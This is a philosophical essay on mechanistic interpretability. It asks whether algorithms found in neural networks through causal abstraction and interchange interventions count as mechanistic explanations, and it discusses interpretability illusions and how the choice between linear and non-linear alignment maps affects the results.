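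If the direction counts as a single candidate, it also passes the matched experiments. The sum h1 + h2 changes with the input, and setting it to a value that some input produces changes the output. On the input 1, holding the sum at 0 gives the units the values (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 0. Yet no influence normally passes through this direction. If an experimenter holds h3 at 1 and changes the input from 1 to 5, h1 rises to 5 but the output stays at 1. The test Baumgartner and Casini recommend therefore gives the right result here.

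The mistake comes from treating h1 and h2 as one part. The direction tracks the input because h1 does, but patching it changes the output because h2 affects the output. On its own, h1 fails the stimulation test, and h2 fails the top-down test because no input activates it. The matching condition works only once we know what the parts are. Someone who claims only that the network implements the algorithm under a permitted re-description can accept the result, because a rotation is permitted, but someone who claims to have found a component cannot.

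Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name. A direction they had learned among the hidden units of one layer strongly affected which name the model chose. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence later computation. They also connect the problem to earlier work on editing facts in language models, where researchers could change a fact by altering layers that did not seem to store it.

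*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a search for illusions may reject good explanations. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

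In the copying network, people can agree on all the numbers and still disagree about whether a patch is misleading. The patched state (3, 2, 1) and the source state (5, 0, 5) both give an output of 5, because the output depends only on the sum 2·h2 + h3. Anyone who thinks only this sum matters will see nothing wrong, since the patch gave it the source's value. But if h2 and h3 are separate parts, the patch produced its effect through a part that is idle in normal operation. The copying network is entirely linear, so there is little reason to favour single units over other directions. In GPT-2, the relevant hidden units each apply a nonlinear function separately, so there is more reason to treat them as parts and to take the warning about misleading patches seriously.

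*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports more generally that common interventions often push a network into internal states that no ordinary input produces. The paper distinguishes harmless departures, which lie in directions that do not affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. To reduce the risk, it changes how the alignment map is trained so that patched states stay closer to natural ones.

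Staying close to natural states does not remove every misleading match. In Sutter and colleagues' example, which combines an idle gender neuron with the direction for the verb's number, the pathway to the verb is always active, so a search for dormant pathways would miss the misleading match. Changing only the subject's gender and checking whether the verb changes would reveal it.

### Computational levels inside a mechanism

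A network's parts and its algorithm can still belong to one explanation, as in the single hierarchy that Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider. At the top, the hand-built network computes whether two relations are the same. One level down, the pair H1 and H2 compares the first two objects, and below that each unit detects one kind of difference. Each step down goes from a whole to a part. But redescribing the pattern (1, 0) as B1 = 0 describes the same part more abstractly, at the same mechanistic level.

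The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers a metaphysical basis for this position in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020). He holds that a higher-level property is an aspect of its realizer, meaning that it consists of only some of the realizer's causal powers. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both make the later layers treat the first pair as different. The pattern (1, 0) could also affect a unit that read H1 alone in a way that (0, 1) could not. The property B1 = 0 includes only the shared power. It is as real as the pattern but is not an additional cause.

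This explains how the pair's activity can be a component while its state realizes a variable. It also explains why K3, which correlates with B1 but lacks B1's powers, does not realize B1. In the copying network, the direction through h1 and h2 combines the correlation of one unit and the power of another, so it is not an aspect of any single component.

Piccinini's view also suggests a way to understand variables that share neurons. In the hand-built network, B1 and B2 are aspects of two separate components. In the trained network, where no one has found separate groups of neurons for them, they may be two aspects of a single component, the first layer. That layer would still make both comparisons, and interchange interventions could change one result without changing the other. But the algorithm's two steps would not correspond to two parts of the network.

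## Functional analysis or mechanistic explanation

An algorithm can help to explain what a network does even if its steps do not correspond to separate parts of the network. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the example of a recipe, which explains how someone who knows nothing about cookery manages to bake a cake, although its steps are not parts of the cook. A functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into an organized set of simpler capacities. Many philosophers of psychology take this to be a different kind of explanation from the mechanistic kind. If they are right, an algorithm could fully explain a network's behaviour before anyone knew which parts carry out its steps; otherwise, it is at best an unfinished account of a mechanism.

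### Cummins's assembly line

Cummins describes two ways to explain a disposition. One is to bring it under a general law. For example, some objects rise when released under water because they weigh less than the water they displace, and Archimedes' principle then implies a net upward force. The other is to analyse the disposition into further dispositions of the thing or of its components, so that exercising these in an organized way amounts to exercising the original one. He calls the organization a program, meaning that one could write it as a program or flow chart.

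He compares this to an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker or machine can complete a certain task, and because performing these tasks in an organized way results in the product. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whatever we cite to explain what the whole line can do. If the line makes several products, a worker's skill may matter to one and be irrelevant to another.

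A thing therefore has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of a system. It has the function of doing φ if it can do φ in that system and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by citing this ability. The heart functions as a pump because we cite its pumping to explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. The heart also makes a noise, but "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because we don't normally use the noise to explain anything.

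In the assembly line example, each simpler capacity belongs to a part, the worker who does that task. In the cake example, they all belong to the cook, so we speak of the function of stirring and not of the function of the cook. Cummins counts both as functional analysis. His opponents accept the assembly line analysis, but they disagree with his followers about analyses that name no parts and those that identify parts only by what they do.

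Some analyses explain much more than others. Cummins holds that an analysis is more interesting the simpler the analysing capacities are than the analysed one, the more they differ from it in type, and the more complex the organization that connects them. Analysing the capacity to solve logic problems into capacities to store ones and zeros meets all three criteria well, unlike analysing the noise of the circulatory system into the noises of its parts.

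By this standard, the algorithm for the same-or-different task has some interest, because it reduces a relation between relations to three comparisons of two values. The circuit M* counts as implementing that algorithm under a translation, but it looks much worse if we analyse it as it is wired. Its variable D2 computes the whole answer in one step, so citing D2's capacity only restates the capacity we wanted to explain.

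### The mechanism sketch argument

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that functional analysis is not a separate kind of explanation at all. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, a 2022 paper that reconstructs their argument, lists the three kinds of functional analysis they discuss:

- Task analysis: breaking a capacity into sub-capacities, as when we analyse following a recipe into reading, recognizing the ingredients and so on.
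- Analysis by internal states: citing states that we identify by their roles, as when we say that a woman waved because she wanted to greet a friend and believed the friend would see her.
- Boxology: dividing a system into components that we identify by what they do. The name comes from diagrams with boxes for the components and arrows for the flow of information. A diagram of face recognition might have a box that stores the faces a person has seen.

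None of these mentions any structure in the brain. But in a 2007 book, Craver had used the term "mechanism sketch" for a model that describes some parts, activities or organization of a mechanism and leaves gaps. Black boxes mark some of the gaps, and vague verbs such as "activate" or "inhibit" cover others. Piccinini and Craver use this idea to argue as follows:

1. Psychological explanations of capacities are functional analyses.
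2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Psychological explanations are therefore mechanistic.

Almost all the disagreement is about step 2, which Piccinini and Craver defend separately for each kind of functional analysis. They say that in task analysis, a sub-capacity helps to explain the whole only if it belongs to specific components or to a specific configuration of them. Without a link to components, the sub-capacities may be "arbitrary partitions of the system's capacities", or describe a causal structure that the system could have had but does not.

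The same-or-different task illustrates both dangers. One could divide a network's capacity to do the task into a capacity to do it on weekdays and a capacity to do it at weekends. Together these make up the whole capacity, but the division is arbitrary. Or one could propose that the network counts the 1s in its input. When every object is 0 or 1, the right answer is 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so counting always gives the right answer. The hand-built network could have worked that way, but it doesn't, because its first layer responds to (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the same way and the later layers cannot recover the count.

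The arguments about the other two kinds of functional analysis are similar. Piccinini and Craver hold that the states in an analysis by internal states must be states of the system's components, since otherwise nothing would distinguish an explanation from a model that merely predicts behaviour. They say that requiring real components in boxology leads to better descriptions than accepting any diagram that fits the data. According to Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, these arguments rest on the idea that activities and the things engaged in them depend on each other. For example, a comparison requires something that does the comparing. Critics accept this but deny that explaining something by an activity requires describing the thing engaged in it.

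Piccinini, then, does not see functional analysis and mechanistic explanation as rivals. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post that announced a draft of the paper, he and Craver describe how a functional analysis becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills in the missing structural aspects. Anyone who says that an algorithm gives us a functional analysis rather than a mechanism is using their opponents' contrast. Piccinini and Craver would ask how much of the mechanism the algorithm describes.

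Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, notes that Piccinini and Craver still leave psychologists free to choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to run and which concepts to use.

*The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) traces much of the contrast between function and mechanism to the digital computer. A general-purpose computer uses the same hardware for every program, so the program explains each particular capacity. If the brain were such a computer, one could study thought by working out its programs and ignoring the neurons. Boone and Piccinini think that cognitive neuroscience has abandoned this division of labour and now looks for mechanisms at many levels, none of which is the only cognitive level.

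A trained network does not fit neatly on either side of the old division. The chip that runs it is reusable hardware of the kind that inspired the division, but the weights are specific to what the network has learned, and they determine how its units affect one another. So when we ask which structural details an algorithm leaves out, the relevant ones are the network's units and weights. The transistors matter only for explaining how the chip runs the network.

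### The case for a separate kind of explanation

Opponents of the argument hold that an explanation can meet every reasonable standard without identifying components. Weiskopf's *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011) begins with one of Cummins's later examples, in which an afterimage seen against a wall seems to shrink as we walk towards the wall. Cummins explains this by our abilities to tell that an object is present, to determine its distance and the size of its retinal image, and to compute its apparent size from these. All these abilities belong to the whole person.

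A functional analysis can be right or wrong and more or less detailed, and evidence can support it. If we analyse a child's ability to do division as a combination of copying numbers, multiplying and adding, we need separate evidence that the child can do these things. Weiskopf concludes that analyses without components can meet the standards Craver sets for mechanistic models, which answers the charge that all such analyses are arbitrary. But a child who can multiply might still divide by some other method, so we also need evidence that the child uses these abilities when dividing.

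Weiskopf's other examples do have components and a causal order, but their components need not match any parts of the brain. A model called JIM recognizes objects through seven layers. The early layers find edges and then features such as corners, later ones work out simple three-dimensional shapes and how they are arranged, and the last one identifies the object. Like people, JIM recognizes objects well despite changes in their size and position but does worse when the image is rotated. The brain might carry out these stages without a separate region for each one. The model groups processes by what they do, even where the groups cut across anatomical divisions, which he calls functional abstraction.

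JIM even includes connections that its designers know to be unreal, which synchronize the firing of some cells at infinite speed. Weiskopf regards these as useful fictions that nobody needs to replace. But they are weak evidence against Piccinini and Craver, because JIM's designers say that infinite speed is much more than the task requires, and real neurons do synchronize their firing. A mechanist can therefore treat the links as a simplified description of something in the brain whose workings remain unknown. The layers are a better example, since an account of what a stage does isn't incomplete just because several brain regions share the work.

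A memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg shows how much one can explain without any structural detail. Rumana recounts that the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used it against the sketch argument in 2017. Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the test number had been on the list and another if it had not, and they took equally long in both cases. Sternberg inferred that they checked the test number against every entry, even after finding a match. If they had stopped at a match, they would have been faster on average when there was one. With six entries, for example, they would have needed 3.5 comparisons on average to find a match and six to rule one out.

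People took as long to say yes as to say no because they went through the whole list either way. Shapiro argues that this explanation is sufficient, and that facts about the parts of the brain involved would add nothing to it. David Barrett had also defended psychological explanations of this kind in 2014. Behaviour includes more than right and wrong answers. For instance, a person who multiplies by repeated addition will slow down as the multiplier grows, while someone who uses another method may not.

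Behavioural evidence of this kind has limits. People might compare the test number with all the entries at once and wait for the last comparison to finish, which would also make the two times equal. A reader who commented on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* pointed out that one needs details of the implementation to predict how long a process will take. The reader still thought that task analysis explains something. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon predicted with about 90 per cent accuracy how people would solve puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and that success would be a striking accident if their analysis captured nothing real.

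Barberis argues that leaving out structure can be a rational choice rather than a shortcoming. If a more precise description fits only some of the models that another description fits, this smaller set applies to fewer possible systems, so the added precision reduces generality. In an example he takes from Weiskopf, simple units in the horseshoe crab's compound eye inhibit their neighbours. The vertebrate retina has several layers and many more types of cell, but its receptors also inhibit one another. In both eyes this inhibition may produce the light or dark stripes that appear where a gradual change in brightness ends. A detailed model of the crab's eye would miss what the two eyes have in common.

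This creates a dilemma for Piccinini and Craver. If mechanists value generality, they should accept a functional analysis that omits detail to gain generality. If they don't, functional analysis serves a purpose that mechanistic explanation doesn't, so it can't simply be an incomplete mechanistic explanation. Barberis thinks that mechanists do value generality and should therefore stop treating functional analyses as faulty.

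Other critics had argued that functional analyses do explain. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* questions whether that matters to step 2. Piccinini and Craver say that functional analyses explain nothing unless evidence about components supports them. That is a norm for good explanations, whereas step 2 describes what psychologists' explanations are. Arguing for the norm therefore doesn't establish step 2, just as arguing that everyone ought to obey the speed limit doesn't show that everyone does.

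According to the paper, an explanation that never mentions the brain counts as a mechanism sketch only if the person giving it intends its terms to refer to neural structures. One could look for evidence of this intention in psychologists' work, for example by checking whether they replace functional terms with neural ones over time. The philosopher Catherine Stinson found cases in research on attention and memory where they had not done so. But the paper adds that psychologists might mean to refer to neural structures without ever naming them.

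This objection succeeds against an argument about what psychologists currently do, but it does little to settle what an algorithm explains about a network. Someone who swaps activations to test for B1 clearly means to refer to something in the network. How good the explanation is remains open, and we need a norm to judge that.

### Single behaviours and the tasks they answer to

Rumana defends a narrower version of the sketch argument. She concedes that it fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, since the same type of behaviour can have the same functional pattern in systems with different parts, and for contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another. Sternberg's explanation is contrastive because it explains why people took as long as they did, rather than longer, when the number was absent. But she argues that an explanation of a whole individual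 event, such as one person's response on one trial, has to cover everything that made a difference to it, including the things involved as well as their activities. An explanation that omits the things is therefore incomplete.

Interpretability researchers ask questions of each kind. The question "Why did this network answer 'false' on this input rather than 'true'?" is contrastive, and the values of B1 and B2 may be enough to answer it. A complete account of how the network produced that output would include K1 and the other units that match no variable in the algorithm.

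Rumana then raises a problem for even the narrower argument. A functional analysis in psychology often explains how people respond correctly, and correctness depends on the task. In Sternberg's experiment, marks on paper stood for numbers, and his instructions determined which lever was right. Rumana proposes that the analysis matches the structure of the task with the structure of the mechanism. For instance, the relation between the test number and the list corresponds to the step at which the person works out whether the number was on the list.

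If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, such an explanation contains something that no description of the mechanism supplies, and the sketch argument fails. The argument survives if a task is just what a mechanism does or has the function of doing. Rumana favours the view that tasks are independent, but she defends only the claim that the argument fails if they are.

The independent view looks natural in machine learning because researchers usually fix the right answers before they train the network. The algorithm for the same-or-different task also plays both roles. "B1 = 1 if the first two objects match" describes a relation between the objects, and researchers also use B1 to describe a state of the network. The weights explain why the hand-built network outputs 0.01 on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), but explaining why that answer is correct also requires saying what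 the inputs and outputs stand for. A mechanist could reply that mechanistic explanations often mention a system's surroundings. For Rumana this would not be enough, because the surroundings do not make the answer correct in the way that they cause it.

### Gaps and abstractions

Barberis's dilemma has less force if we distinguish gaps from abstraction. An explanation has a gap if it omits something that makes a difference to the phenomenon, and is abstract if what it omits makes no difference. This distinction partly answers Weiskopf's complaint that the idea of a sketch fails to distinguish false models from those that merely lack detail.

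Several mechanists accept that an explanation can leave out detail. Boone and Piccinini argued in 2016 that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation does so, because it includes only the components, powers and organization that produce the phenomenon. In 2013 Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defended explanations that leave out almost everything about a mechanism's parts except how they are connected. They discussed network motifs, wiring patterns that recur in systems such as gene regulation. In one common motif, a gene switches on a second gene, and a third gene responds only when both are active. If the second gene's product takes time to build up, the third gene does not respond to brief signals. This follows from the wiring and the delay, whatever molecules are involved.

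Craver himself has accepted very abstract diagrams. Barberis reports that Craver compares drawings of individual neurons in the hippocampus with computational models that show only what each of its regions does, and says that each kind of representation helps us predict, explain and control the hippocampus's behavior. Mechanists who agree with Craver can value generality and still reject a functional analysis that has gaps.

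Whether an omission is a gap depends on what we want to explain. The hand-built network needs the units K3 and K4 only when the objects can be numbers other than 0 and 1. An explanation that omits them is therefore merely abstract for the simpler task but has a gap for the harder one. Omitting K1 leaves a gap in either case.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins apply a related idea to artificial networks that serve as models of the brain. Neuroscientists say that two animals have the same mechanism even though their neurons don't correspond one to one. Cao and Yamins therefore propose to match models to brains by the same principles that researchers use to match one brain to another, despite critics' objection that a model's units don't correspond to particular neurons. They also require the model to be detailed enough to run and produce behaviour from an input.

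One could adapt this standard to algorithms in networks by comparing networks that have learned the same task from different random starting weights. An explanation of what these networks share could omit any differences that disappear under a suitable matching of the networks. The proposal still needs a limit on which matchings are suitable.

Abstraction alone does not make an algorithm mechanistic. Levy and Bechtel's wiring diagrams omit what the parts are made of but keep the parts and their connections, while an algorithm might keep neither. If B1 and B2 are two aspects of the same layer, the algorithm correctly describes two contributions to the answer, but not how parts of that layer produce them. Here too, whether this is a gap depends on the question. It is a gap if we want to know how damage to particular units would affect the answers, but it may not be if we only want to know why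 swapping B1 changes them.

### Three ways to arrive at an algorithm

Researchers can propose an algorithm from a network's behaviour alone, find its variables in a layer with a learned alignment map, or trace its steps through the weights. Suppose all three methods lead to the same algorithm, with B1, B2 and C. The two sides would describe the results roughly as follows.

| How researchers found the algorithm | Defenders of the sketch argument | Their opponents |
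|---|---|---|
| From behaviour alone | A conjecture about the mechanism, with all the structure missing | A functional analysis, which explains if the evidence favours it over others |
| With a learned map to a layer | A sketch that locates some of the states | A functional model, whose variables need not match separate parts |
| By tracing its steps through the weights | A mechanistic explanation, possibly an abstract one | A mechanistic explanation, in addition to a functional analysis that other networks may share |

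If the objects are only ever 0 or 1, answers alone are poor evidence for this algorithm. Counting the 1s gives the same answers, and so does comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth. More varied objects rule out this other pairing. On the input A, B, C, C, for example, both of its pairs differ, so it would give the answer "true", which is wrong. Psychologists could also measure how long people take, but timing rarely helps with a simple layered network, because it performs the same number of steps on every input. The network's errors, if it makes any, are more useful. An opponent of the sketch argument should therefore be slower to accept an analysis based on behaviour for such a network than for a person.

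A learned map adds a good deal. It identifies the layer and the directions in which B1 and B2 appear, and interchange interventions show that changing them has the effects the algorithm predicts. For anyone who defines implementation as abstraction under a permitted translation, this may be all that the claim requires. But the result still lacks several structural facts:

- which weights compute the relation within each pair from the objects
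- how the units of the layer divide or share this work
- which later weights and units combine the two relations into an answer
- which other units the network needs, as the hand-built network needs K1
- whether a swap works through the connections that normally produce the answer.

In Piccinini and Craver's terms, these facts are gaps if they make a difference to the capacity we want to explain, and most of them do. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy doesn't fill them, because it measures how the output responds, not how the weights produce the response. Weiskopf could accept the whole list and still count the algorithm as an explanation, since he doesn't require a model's components to be distinct parts of the system. But the last item should worry him too. In the copying network, a direction through one unit that does nothing and another that is normally inactive passed every interchange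 test. A functional model that treats this direction as a stage of normal processing gets the causal order wrong as well as leaving out structure.

We have the facts on the list for the hand-built network, and both sides would call an account that includes them a mechanistic explanation. They would still disagree about what the algorithm explains on its own. Opponents could say that the algorithm alone explains what this network has in common with another that follows the same steps with different parts. Piccinini and Craver could agree that the algorithm describes a shared pattern but insist that it explains either network only because each has components that fit the pattern.

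### Whether training gives a network the function of computing

On Piccinini's account of physical computation, we cannot avoid this dispute by saying that a network is a computer and that its program explains what it does. A system computes only if it is a mechanism that has the function of manipulating some kind of vehicle, such as a voltage, according to a rule that depends only on differences between the vehicles and not on what they are made of. A stomach does not compute, because digestion depends on the food's chemistry. A rock does not compute either, because it has no such function, however we group its states.

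Artificial networks easily meet the condition about vehicles, since the same network can run on very different hardware. The condition about functions is harder to meet. Piccinini holds that a part of an organism has a function if it regularly contributes to the organism's goals, such as survival, and that an artefact gets its functions from the goals of the people who make or use it. A network that people train to solve the same-or-different task therefore has the function of solving that task.

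This does not mean that the network has the function of following a particular algorithm. Ordinary training rewards right answers, not the steps that lead to them, so a network that compares pairs and one that has memorized a table could both have the function of solving the task. To show that the first layer has the function of comparing, one must show that its comparisons contribute to the answer, which is a claim about a component. The idle variable D1 in the circuit M* makes no such contribution, so Piccinini can deny that M* computes by the usual algorithm.

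Other philosophers base functions on history, so that a part's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Cummins rejects this as a general account, because what a thing does is normally irrelevant to how it came to be there. The closest case he can think of is a designer who sees something do a job in one system and puts a similar thing into another. Training seems to come closer, because a weight's effect on the errors helps determine how the weight changes at each step. What a unit did earlier therefore partly explains what it is like now. But training adjusts existing units without choosing which ones to keep. An idle unit may still have most of its original random weights, and its presence in the trained network would be no evidence that it has a function.

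Functions also help with the network that follows the algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. If the network's function is to solve the original task, its answer on that pair is a mistake, even though an algorithm with the exception built in fits the network better. But the two accounts of function can conflict here. If the training data wrongly labelled that pair as matching and the network learned to reproduce the label, its answer is an error when its function is defined by its users' goals, but not when its function is defined by what training reinforced.

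## How much freedom the mapping may have

A match between a network and an algorithm supports these views only if the two could have failed to match. With a flexible enough alignment map, almost any algorithm might fit. The match would then not show that parts of the network carry out the algorithm's steps, or that the algorithm captures anything distinctive about the network.

Philosophers first met this problem in much simpler systems. Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock implements every automaton that takes no inputs, John Searle made a similar argument in 1992, and Geiger, Harding and Icard trace an earlier version to Ian Hinckfuss. These arguments treated the state of a computation as one undivided item and placed very few constraints on the mapping. Many philosophers assumed that stricter conditions, such as Chalmers's requirement that a state have separate substates with the right causal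 dependences, would rule out the trivial cases. Causal abstraction imposes conditions of this kind, but it faces a triviality argument too.

### Why any algorithm fits under an unrestricted map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves the task, so that every interchange intervention gives the predicted output. The map must be invertible and must treat each layer separately, but it can otherwise be as complicated as one likes. The assumptions are:

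- Countable inputs: one could list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of text and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real numbers.
- No lost information: two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
- Reachable answers: in every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- Enough room: the network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that respects their dependencies, and a spare unit in every layer.
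- Correct answers: the network solves the task on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove, for example, that a transformer (the usual design for such models) with random weights almost certainly loses no information if its numbers have unlimited precision. But the small hand-built network loses information, including the number of 1s in its input, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a mapping between this network and the algorithm that counts the 1s.

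The proof constructs a suitable map, as a small example shows. Suppose another network for the same-or-different task does keep all sixteen inputs apart, and one of its layers has three units. Each input's code is its objects read as a binary number, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7. The map re-describes the layer with three new coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and one spare. Whenever the network runs normally, the map sets all three coordinates to the input's code. B1's coordinate alone then determines its value: 13 means B1 is 1, and 7 means it is 0.

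Suppose 13 is the base and 7 is the source, and we swap the coordinate for B1. The coordinates change from (13, 13, 13) to (7, 13, 13). No input produces this combination, so the map can assign it to any unused pattern of activations. The algorithm outputs 1 after this swap, so we choose a pattern that makes the later layers output 1. At least one such pattern exists because every answer is reachable, and there are infinitely many because a small enough change to the activations leaves the answer the same. We can treat every other mixed combination the same way, and we never run out of patterns if the inputs are countable. If the base and the source are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network's answer is already right. For deeper networks, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to preserve information about earlier variables.

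In this construction, the map looks up the values of the variables, computes the algorithm's answer and picks activations that produce it. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce each answer. The construction resembles Chalmers's device with a dial and a record of its inputs, which implements every automaton with the right input-output behaviour. The coordinate for B1 is no more closely related to the first pair of objects than to anything else about the input, so the perfect match is no evidence of how the network compares objects.

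The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map as a form of extreme overfitting, and they do not claim that one could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. For example, if the map is a table of codes for sixteen inputs, it has no entry for a seventeenth.

### What flexible maps learn in practice

Sutter and colleagues also tested three kinds of map that one can fit to a real network. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged, and a search builds the group of neurons for each variable by adding one neuron at a time. A linear map rotates the activations, as in distributed alignment search. A non-linear map passes them through a second neural network whose input can always be recovered from its output.

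For the same-or-different task, they trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, which answered more than 99 per cent of test items correctly. They fitted the maps to 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 others. With linear maps, the algorithm with B1 and B2 and the algorithm with B1 alone both fitted much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found in 2023. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The linear result therefore suggests that the variables are available in the early layers but not in the last one only if there is a reason to prefer linear maps.

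Non-linear maps also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 0.80 on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. Rotations had failed on small random networks in 2023. In the new experiments, the simpler maps reached high scores only gradually, as the networks learned the task.

The algorithm that only carries the first object forward stayed near 0.50 with all three kinds of map. The trained network still kept the object's identity, since Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million, in any of ten repetitions. On the data used to fit it, the non-linear map reached 0.99 with only 1,000 interventions but did not exceed 0.55 with the full set. The likely reason is that the network puts inputs that agree on both relations so close together that the map was not powerful enough to separate them all. In the third layer, the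 closest such inputs were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs that differed on a relation.

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as evidence that the required interventions are strikingly difficult to find, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true for the algorithm that carries the first object forward, but the same kind of network learned the interventions for the other two algorithms almost perfectly. The difficulty of learning therefore gives only limited protection against trivial matches.

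Even more surprisingly, Sutter and colleagues found that non-linear maps could fit an algorithm perfectly to larger networks whose weights were still random. The algorithm performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, as GPT-2 small had to do in the sentence about Mary and John. Its one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and the algorithm then outputs the other name. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The algorithm fitted all four sizes before training, although only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn the task.

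The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, even before it had begun to learn the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training, and a linear map came close only once training was complete. Five further versions of this model were trained from different random starting points, and even a complex map failed to align with one of them, although that version had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained the map well enough.

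The theorem does not explain the perfect scores for random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The algorithm cannot be an abstraction of a network that fails the task, because the definition also covers runs without interventions, where the network and the algorithm disagree. The score can still be perfect because a swap between two different inputs usually creates a combination that neither input produces, and the map can send this combination to activations that yield the right name. A researcher can detect this problem by checking the network's accuracy without interventions, but that check would not help with a network that solves the task by some other algorithm.

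### Rival algorithms for one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that a single algorithm can match different parts of it. Some researchers propose an algorithm and search for it in the network, while others first isolate a circuit, a small set of parts that drives the behaviour, and then interpret it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, stress that both approaches face this ambiguity, so neither is guaranteed to lead to a single answer.

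A network can realize both a detailed algorithm and a simpler version that leaves out some of its variables, just as an object can be both crimson and red. Having several algorithms is a problem for the view that networks realize algorithms only when they divide the computation differently and neither is a simplification of the other.

Sutter and colleagues tested such a case with six objects in three pairs. The answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks these two conditions and requires both. The other checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The two algorithms give the same answers on every input.

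The researchers trained one set of networks to hold the variables of one algorithm in chosen neurons of the second layer, and another set to hold the variables of a rival algorithm, so they knew which algorithm each network had learned. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored perfectly in that layer, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one set of networks and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both sets, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

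### Restricting the map to linear ones

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's proof then fails, because a linear map cannot assign a separate pattern of activations to every mixed combination. A rotation of 16 dimensions has 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to store the answers to a million interventions. If such a rotation correctly predicts thousands of new interventions, much of the regularity must come from the network. This protection weakens in wider layers, because a full rotation of 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable numbers. In 2023, for example, rotations could fit very wide random networks.

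A restriction that prevents trivial matches may still exclude real ones, so it needs a justification. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, where later layers can easily use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that found variables with linear maps, in tasks including arithmetic, sentiment analysis and factual recall. But these studies assumed that a linear map would reveal any relevant structure, so their results do not show how much structure linear maps miss.

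Some small networks are known exceptions to the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a list of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Two copies of a symbol at different positions therefore lay along the same line, and no linear map could separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Such models encode the days of the week around a circle, but this is consistent with a common reading of the hypothesis, which allows a feature to have several dimensions, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace.

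Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of map as a dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in other ways, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network does not use. Experiments cannot easily settle which kind to use, because running one requires choosing a map. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score followed the model's own performance during training much more closely than the non-linear map's did. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for the linear hypothesis, but they admit that they cannot justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had itself learned part of the task.

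The same dispute arose earlier about probing, because a complex probe might compute the information itself instead of finding it in the model. Proposals included measuring how much a probe can memorize and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but none settled the debate. The second proposal also suits alignment maps. The complexity a map needed for a perfect score fell as the Pythia model learned the task, and this fall is more informative about the model than the perfect score is.

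Linearity makes a match better evidence of a useful realization, because it suggests that the network's later layers can easily read the variable. It does not show that the variable corresponds to a working part. In the copying network, the misleading direction that combined two unrelated units passed every interchange test, and it can be found with just a rotation, which is a linear map. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues give conditions under which linear maps can link causally unrelated features, and show in experiments that some do. They still recommend more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check rigorously for spurious pathways. They also warn that a spurious match for a variable does not show that the variable is absent, since the network may represent it non-linearly.

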